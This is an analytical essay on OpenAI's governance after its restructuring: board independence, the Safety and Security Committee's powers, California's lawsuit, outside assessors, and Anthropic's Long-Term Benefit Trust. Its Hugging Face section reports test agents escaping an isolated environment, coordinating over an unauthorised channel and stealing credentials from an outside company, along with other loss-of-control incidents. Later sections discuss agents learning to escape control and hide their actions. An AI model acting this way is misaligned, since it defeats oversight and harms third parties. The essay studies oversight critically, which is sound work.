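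The chief executives of BNY and Nubank are the doubtful cases. If only Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi fail the independence test, five of OpenAI's nine directors pass, a bare majority. If either bank's chief executive also fails, the board loses its independent majority. The NYSE's limit of 2 percent of the other firm's revenue applies to customers as well as suppliers. A bank with revenue of $20 billion could therefore spend $400 million a year on OpenAI's products and its chief executive would still pass. Smaller businesses built on OpenAI's models, like Sierra or Poe, reach the limit at much lower spending.

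The ties also create different incentives. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models wants them released soon, but it would suffer badly if they leaked its clients' data, so its chief executive might favour caution. An investor in AI data centres gains when AI companies grow quickly. Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers give him a similar interest, even though he reportedly took no equity in the restructured company.

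OpenAI classes every director on its published list except Altman as independent, but the list predates the appointments of Vélez and Vince. The Foundation's announcement of those appointments described their experience in finance and philanthropy but did not mention that their banks were OpenAI customers. Neither the classification nor the announcement answers the critics' point about commercial ties. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the independence requirement and calls for it to publish the standard the board applies.

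The company must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had neither publicly confirmed that the committees existed nor named their members. A nominating committee has less influence at OpenAI than at a listed company because the Foundation appoints the directors.

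### One person with two duties

Nine people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. As Foundation directors, they must put its mission first in everything. When they act as company directors, they must consider only the mission on safety matters, but must also weigh stockholders' returns on other matters.

The two roles conflict most obviously when the Foundation and the company deal with each other. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. For example, the Foundation might want 50 engineers to test models for the SSC, while the company's board wants to keep them on products. If the company's board refused, nine of the eleven Foundation directors deciding whether to insist would be the same people who had refused.

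If the company's board neglects safety, the Foundation can respond by replacing it. But all nine of the company's directors may vote on that decision at the Foundation, and they need only six votes to keep their seats. Not For Private Gain argues that if the overlapping directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control means very little and would mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

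OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", a concern that deserves some weight. A separate Foundation board might know too little to supervise the company, and it could spend months arguing with the company's directors. In Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish data, the most profitable companies shared a director or two with their foundations, but this supports only a small overlap. Denmark's governance code recommends that most of a foundation's directors stay off the boards of its subsidiaries, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

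Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide it, so a company employee helps teach the directors when to act against the company's interests.

#### The second nonprofit-only director

The Attorneys General also wanted more directors who serve only the Foundation, so it must have at least one besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee by late October 2026.

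Delaware and California describe the requirement differently. In Delaware's summary, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that. California's memorandum requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline. If it means in office in October 2025, he does not count, and one of the original overlapping directors must leave the company's board.

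OpenAI's description supports the first reading, since the company promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only at the Foundation. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the Attorneys General but did not say that the appointment fulfilled this one. Bonta may well accept him, because he serves the term's evident purpose and has more relevant expertise than most candidates.

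The readings lead to different boards. In October 2025, one of the Foundation's eight directors served only on the nonprofit's board. Now two of eleven do. If a director who serves on both boards also left the company's board, there would be three, and they would need only three more votes for a majority.

A nonprofit-only director owes no duty to the company's investors, but the Foundation is an investor. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards haste and could bias the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). On paper, the mission-only rule addresses the problem by barring the committee from considering stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, so the committee cannot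 treat a larger endowment as a reason to approve a release.

### Who can enforce the terms

Enforcement depends on where each promise is written down.

| Term | Where it appears, besides the agreements with the states | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's power over company directors | Company charter | Foundation, Attorneys General |
| Approval rights over structural changes | Company charter and related documents | Foundation, Attorneys General |
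| Mission-only rule | Company charter | Foundation as a stockholder, Attorneys General |
| SSC's approval right | Unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company | Foundation, Attorneys General |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | Unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company | Foundation, Attorneys General |
| Independent majority and committees | No other public source | Attorneys General |
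| Second nonprofit-only director | OpenAI's published description of its structure | Attorneys General |
| Annual public report on the mission | No other public source | Attorneys General |

The Foundation is in a stronger legal position than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who sued the company's parent. A judge ruled that they had no right to sue on the company's behalf, whereas the Foundation, as a parent, would sue its subsidiary in its own name. But most of the people who would authorise the lawsuit are also directors of that subsidiary, so the Attorneys General are the only enforcers who are clearly separate from OpenAI.

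Disputes under the California memorandum go to the state court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives employees, users and the public no right to sue, although everyone alive is a beneficiary of the charity. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries and can act if the Foundation's directors breach their duties, for instance by letting the SSC approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

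The Attorneys General have better access to information than the public. Senior company executives must be available to California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own Class N rights. California can hire experts to examine those plans at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not include a veto, but it allows enough time to ask a court to intervene.

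The Attorney General, an elected official, still has to choose to bring a case. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, so a later Attorney General with other priorities could release OpenAI from it.

Outsiders can check much less. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted several documents that OpenAI had not published:

- the board resolution of September 15, 2024, that defines the SSC's authority;
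- the contract that gives the SSC its approval right;
- the agreement on staff and resources;
- the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

California is entitled to a copy of the approval contract, but the public cannot read it. OpenAI had also not published its first annual report on the mission by then, though the report was not yet overdue. OpenAI could use that report to answer many of these questions.

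### What a stock market listing could change

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). On September 29, Sam Altman postponed the listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026). He said going public before then could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Mint, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*).

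OpenAI still depends on investors while it is private. It lost $39 billion in 2025 and is seeking at least $30 billion more from private sources. Large private investors can press their views in person, whereas stock market investors express theirs through a daily share price that every employee with shares can see.

If the company listed its shares, the exchange's independence tests would apply, but perhaps not its requirement for an independent majority. The Foundation alone chooses the directors, so the company would probably qualify for the exemption for controlled companies. The memorandum's own requirement for an independent majority would still apply, and the audit committee would have to meet the stricter federal standard.

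A listing would probably give the public more information about the directors, because listed companies disclose their directors' pay and business dealings. Listed companies also usually have to file their bylaws and their most important contracts, which could show whether Schizer described the dismissal rule correctly, and perhaps the terms of the SSC's approval right.

Going public would also let many more stockholders sue over the balancing duty. Delaware requires a 2 percent stake at a private company, which is about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Some of the new plaintiffs might want more caution and others less, though the mission-only rule should protect directors from complaints that a safety decision cost too much.

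New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that the March fundraising alone could have reduced it from 26 percent to about 22 percent. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's Class N rights, but it makes it easier to assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove a mission-minded director.

The greater danger is that bankers or investors ask for changes to the Class N stock as a condition of the listing. The company could not make them without the Foundation's approval and notice to the Attorneys General. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm now that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract would stay in force after the listing.

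### Whether the nonprofit kept control

Jennings announced that her conditions would secure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission. OpenAI says the nonprofit has always controlled the business and still does, and it calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

Not For Private Gain agrees that the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority stockholder with no special powers. But it finds a clear loss compared with the old structure. The nonprofit used to manage the whole enterprise, and profit came second to the mission in every decision. Now the mission has that priority only on safety and security. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps and its exclusive authority over AGI once OpenAI had built it.

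The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the terms were final, that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, which would mean there was little nonprofit control left to preserve. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement largely consistent with the old one on paper, but noted that the two boards were almost identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman.

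Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the nonprofit's current control with what OpenAI had proposed or with what the nonprofit had before. Jennings and Bonta did preserve control that OpenAI had proposed to abolish, but the critics are right that its scope shrank. It is hard to see how the nonprofit has the same control as before when it used to decide everything and now decides some things.

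However, the critics may overrate what was lost. In 2023 the directors had complete legal authority, but their dismissal of the chief executive lasted only five days. Halting one release would be easier for them than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees would be less likely to threaten to leave over it. Even Not For Private Gain concedes that state oversight might be greater in practice than before, because the Attorneys General now have specific promises to check and can ask about them at regular meetings.

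The narrower power is most useful when a decision is presented as a safety question. Many decisions that shape a company's appetite for risk are ordinary business matters, such as how much computing power to buy, how fast to grow and what to promise investors. The company's directors may lawfully weigh profit when making them. By the time a finished model reaches the SSC, these decisions may have made a delay very expensive, and the committee's members are supposed to ignore that expense.

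## How OpenAI's safety committee used its powers in 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

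Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works, but he was under oath, and plenty of people at OpenAI would know if he had invented the delays. His testimony is good evidence that a part-time director with no seat on the company's board can delay a product. If a release needs the committee's approval, its members can delay it by requesting information, without having to win a vote against management.

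In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models, the length of the delays, their dates or the committee's reasons. Some of the delays may therefore have come before the restructuring of October 2025. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for better safeguards would both fit his description. The missing details also make the lack of pushback hard to interpret. Management may accept the committee's authority even when a delay hurts the business, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did it little harm.

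Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this description leaves out the oversight role the nonprofit accepted in its agreements with the two Attorneys General.

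An oversight committee exists in case employees get safety wrong, and Taylor's answer did not allow for that possibility. In fairness, he was asked about research staff, and employees do keep products safe from day to day at any company. His view matters in practice because he is one of the people who would decide whether the SSC needs its own staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

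OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the attack. Not For Private Gain assembles the sequence from OpenAI's own reports and press coverage:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin to communicate on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
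| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server |
| July 7 | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, so nobody could have told the SSC about it while it was happening. The earlier events are a better test of whether the committee was kept informed, because some people at OpenAI knew about them. One team noticed the message board in May without understanding its significance, and by early July others knew that agents had brought down a server.

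In early September, Not For Private Gain could not tell from the public evidence whether anyone had informed the committee of these earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that followed. If nobody told the committee, its members were in much the same position as the directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, even though OpenAI had since given the committee formal powers. If somebody did tell them, they let the evaluations resume on July 7, or at least did not stop them. The two cases call for different remedies, because the first would be a failure of information and the second a failure of judgment.

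The first seems somewhat more likely, given what OpenAI had promised to send the committee. OpenAI's 2024 *update on safety and security practices* committed the company to giving the SSC regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after their release, along with regular updates from the safety and security teams. A server crash during an internal evaluation is neither an assessment of a model nor monitoring of a released one, so the committee might have heard about it only if someone on those teams thought it worth mentioning. In May, the people who found the message board did not know it was important.

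A firmer rule would be to report every escape from a test environment to the committee automatically, whether or not staff think it matters. This would burden members, who have other jobs, with many trivial incidents. But the rule would not depend on employees recognising a new kind of danger the first time they saw it.

The committee's contacts inside the company were also changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's first year under the 2025 agreements, counts four safety-focused teams OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years. OpenAI dissolved the latest, the Preparedness team, shortly before the incident. Reorganising a team does not necessarily end its work, but each departure removes someone Kolter might have called.

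OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. This is a proper job for the committee unless its members knew about the warnings, in which case they would be supervising an inquiry into decisions they had shared in.

### Releases, training and internal testing

Kolter's examples all concerned releases, where the SSC's powers are clearest, but the Hugging Face incident involved no release decision. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. Passing a release review also does not make a model safe to test, because the model can behave differently when some safeguards are removed. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes some safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models.

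The committee's remit includes safety practices in "model development", so its members could reasonably have asked how OpenAI isolated its test environments, or whether anyone was monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the tests. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for such reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". However, a right to ask is less useful than a right to approve when members do not know there is a problem.

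The company's written policies have a similar gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, also covers models that only its staff use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to Not For Private Gain, this second policy mostly covers models deployed outside the company. Breaking it can cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, so the policy backed by legal penalties applies less to internal testing than the Preparedness Framework does.

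Not For Private Gain treats the second framework as evidence that OpenAI is retreating from the first. That may be too harsh, since most companies would put only what the law requires into a document the state can enforce. But the second framework leaves the SSC as one of the few bodies that could hold OpenAI to its stricter promises about internal use.

### The pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most powerful models several times in August and September 2026. These decisions cost money and might look as if the safety committee made them.

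The first case concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. On August 18 the company announced that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and formally classified Astra as critical on September 1. AFP reported that the release to selected customers began on September 3.

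According to Not For Private Gain, the framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not done so when it classed Astra as critical, and it chose the safeguards as it went along. If the SSC reviewed the release, its members had no written standard to apply and had to judge for themselves whether the precautions were good enough.

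Later in September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Not For Private Gain credits "the company" with the August pause, and OpenAI's own statement uses "we". Neither wording distinguishes management from the SSC, nor does an announcement that "OpenAI" has paused or shelved something. Management may have decided alone, the committee may have required the decision, or executives may have acted because they expected the committee to object. In that last case, the committee would have influenced the decision without issuing a formal order, which would fit Kolter's account of a company that does not push back.

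The committee's involvement matters most in the release of Astra, because the decision to sell a model with critical cyber capabilities is probably the clearest test of the SSC's approval right. If the right works as written, the committee must at least have accepted the release, but if executives could release Astra without its consent, the right is much narrower than its wording suggests.

The pauses show that OpenAI will give up some speed and revenue for safety after a serious incident. But they support the case for independent directors only if those directors helped bring them about, because a chief executive facing state investigators, angry customers and a damaged reputation has his own reasons to slow down.

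### Part-time members without staff

All SSC members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the company must provide the staff the Foundation reasonably needs.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists heads of life sciences, of AI resilience, and of civil society and philanthropy, as well as a chief financial officer and a director of operations. The head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, is a co-founder of OpenAI and could presumably help the committee understand a technical report. But his programme makes grants in areas such as model safety and preparedness for biological threats, which is different from supervising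 the company. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in March and had not appointed a chief executive by September.

The Foundation could afford to hire specialists to help the committee. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.6 million in 2024. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, at most 1 percent of the 2026 figure. They could read incident logs, interview engineers and tell the members which of the company's reports to doubt.

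Who employs the specialists would also matter. Engineers borrowed from the company would return to the managers whose work they had checked. Staff hired by the Foundation would be freer to report bad news, but might find it harder to learn how OpenAI's systems work.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation announced on September 9, 2026, that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Some had complained that the directors who arrived after November 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Christiano has spent most of his career on AI safety. He led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

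Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explains that he now sees a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His argument has two parts:

- AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and progress might accelerate very quickly.
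- Developers train their agents to earn as much reward as possible. Agents trained this way could learn to escape human control and hide what they are doing. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

He puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs that do not come from a precise model. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He lists slowing development, where necessary, among the steps a developer can take on its own.

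A director with these views is strongly focused on safety. Even at an estimated risk of 4 percent, a delay of several months could seem worthwhile if it reduced the risk appreciably. Because he sits only on the Foundation's board, he owes his duty to its mission and not to the company's stockholders. He is also well placed to notice when a technical explanation from management does not make sense, which few of his fellow directors could do.

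But he has one vote on the committee and one of eleven on the Foundation's board, and he is part-time like the other members. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal deals with an obvious conflict of interest, but it also takes one of the government's specialists off the work he knows best.

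Christiano writes that his decision to join neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, there is little such evidence about the SSC. Outsiders can verify when it used its powers, what it asked for and what it learned only from two or three sentences of Kolter's testimony.

### The October deadline and the first mission report

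Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the late October deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. Despite the doubt about California's wording, even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It calls this the bare minimum and suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident.

The timing does give reason to suspect that OpenAI only wanted to comply. But if so, it could have chosen someone less likely to object to its plans than a researcher who thinks AI could kill most people.

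The company's first annual report on the mission was due at about the same time. News coverage since early September seems not to mention one, though the company could have posted it on its website without attracting much attention.

Not For Private Gain had asked for the first report to cover what part the SSC played in the decisions before the Hugging Face incident, when the committee had delayed or halted a model, and how much money and staff it had. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help settle whether military work counts as a safety and security issue. Finally, it asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. This matters because in November 2023 it was a company lawyer who warned the directors that they might be breaching their duties.

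### California sues the Foundation and the company

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

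The state makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is for breach of the 2025 agreement, so Bonta has not asked the court to decide, as a matter of contract, whether the SSC had the powers and resources that OpenAI agreed to give it. He could still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

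The two claims he chose have practical advantages. To win under the agreement, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise about its governance, and many of those promises are vague. A committee can also have all its formal powers and still fail to prevent an accident. The Unfair Competition Law covers what OpenAI did and told the public, and it carries penalties.

Under the complaint, each defendant could owe up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total could reach $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court might reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, such as one for each misleading statement. The other remedies probably matter more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to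 order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones.

#### The Foundation as a defendant

The complaint's opening refers to both defendants collectively as "OpenAI" and attributes the same conduct to both. In general, though, an owner is not liable for everything its company does. The Foundation could argue that the company's staff designed the tests and chose to continue them. But the Foundation's committee, the SSC, was supposed to oversee those practices. Distancing itself from the decisions would make the Foundation's oversight look weaker, while evidence that the SSC was closely involved would make the Foundation easier to blame.

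Any money the Foundation paid would come from a charity's assets, which the Attorney General is also responsible for protecting. An order that changed how the SSC works would avoid that problem.

Bonta's complaint also quotes a sentence from Christiano's statement, about the risk of losing control of AI, to support the lawsuit. The complaint attributes it to "current and former employees of OpenAI". Christiano is a former employee, but he was joining the board of one of the defendants when he published the sentence. Directors' frank statements about risk may be used in later complaints, and lawyers may advise directors to say less.

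#### OpenAI's reply and the state's access to information

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to deal with misaligned models since the incident, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

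Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated. The similar incidents at other developers do not answer the allegation that OpenAI staff saw the warnings and carried on.

Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

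If the allegation is true, the regular meetings that the 2025 agreement guarantees to the Attorney General are less useful, because executives can attend every quarter and still disclose little. The SSC may learn more, since a company has less reason to be guarded with its own parent's directors than with a government that might sue it. But the committee cannot subpoena anyone and relies on the same executives to answer its questions.

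The lawsuit may reveal more than the agreement has. Much of what is known about the 2023 board, along with Kolter's testimony, came out because Musk sued. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state could ask for the SSC's minutes and question its members under oath about what they knew in June and July. As of the filing, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

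On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models from inside the company. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements are narrower, as their terms show:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
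| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet,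 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he does not think the programme fulfils Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident and object to the new terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make other employees careful about what they tell an assessor.

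The assessors could give the SSC a technical account of the company from people who do not work for the chief executive, which the directors of 2023 lacked. How useful they are to the committee depends on whom they report to. Committee members will be able to read Apollo's two public reports, but OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, and Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The committee would benefit most from the unpublished material.

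OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on oversight and dispute resolution. Assessors would have a much stronger position if they could take refused requests to the SSC, and not only to the staff they are assessing. The committee would also learn what the company was reluctant to let people examine. Better still, the SSC could choose the assessors and set their questions, much as a listed company's compensation committee can hire its own consultants at the company's expense. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 comes closest to the committee's own work, because it will examine how test results inform model release decisions.

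### The White House accord's board committee

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and five other companies signed this voluntary agreement with the Trump administration in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

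The administration met the signatories in December to set dates. According to the White House's account in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January 2027 to check whether the company is keeping to the accord. The companies also agreed to set up internal teams and bring in outside auditors for model safety before the end of 2026.

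This committee would have a weaker role than the SSC. Its stated task is to review compliance, with no mention of approving or halting a release, and the companies have promised only to aim for a meeting. The White House's statement does not define "independent". At Meta, every director on such a committee would serve with Mark Zuckerberg's consent.

OpenAI could give the work to the SSC, whose members owe their duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, or to a committee of the company's board, where several directors have commercial ties to OpenAI. Giving it to the SSC would let the same few people see everything about safety, including the auditor's findings, but would add to the workload of a part-time committee with no known staff. A board committee would spread the work, but the SSC might then hear about an auditor's concerns second-hand.

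Whichever committee meets in January may have little to review. The auditor could have been in place for only a month, and the companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due the day of the meeting.

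## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Before joining OpenAI's safety committee, Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders who elect a majority of the company's directors. Unlike OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release itself, the trustees can only choose directors and give advice, so their effect on a release, a pause or the chief executive's job depends on how those directors vote.

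### How the Trust works

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, but they doubted this was enough, because the public still could not elect, remove or sue its directors.

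Anthropic argued that this gap matters most at companies that can do great harm to people who have no dealings with them. Customers who dislike a product's risks can demand better terms, but other people endangered by an AI system have no contract to renegotiate. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, a stockholder with no financial interest in the company's profits.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the arrangement, which they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers. It works like this:

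1. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.
2. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors.
3. The number of those directors rose in stages, as time passed or the company raised money. The plan was one director out of five, then two, then three. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, four of them for the Trust.
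4. The company must give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. They can also ask for any information or resources they reasonably need, though the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

The Trust's right to notice is weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's approval rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists two events that require notice: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Trustees who objected to either transfer would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace some directors in time.

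The Trust's purpose is also broader than safety. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people it affects. A trustee who ignored stockholders' returns on a safety question would arguably exceed that purpose, whereas OpenAI's charter requires its directors to ignore those returns on such questions.

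Anthropic can enforce the Trust's terms in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. They might sue trustees who seemed hostile to the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who were too lax about safety.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the Trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe, and the required majority grows over time.

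Neither they nor Anthropic gave the percentages when describing the Trust. Longterm Wiki, a website that uses an AI model to check its entries, quotes an older version of the company's charter. According to the site, the threshold from a year after the final phase-in was either 85 percent of the voting power or 75 percent of the founders' voting stock, perhaps with further conditions. I would treat these figures as provisional, and Anthropic has since replaced that charter.

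In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for stockholders to override the Trust. Turning Class T shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. So loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic then filed to sell shares to the public and described a new structure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters. Mowshowitz reports that the number of Class E shares each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees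 with the most votes are those who have already given up some of their financial interest.

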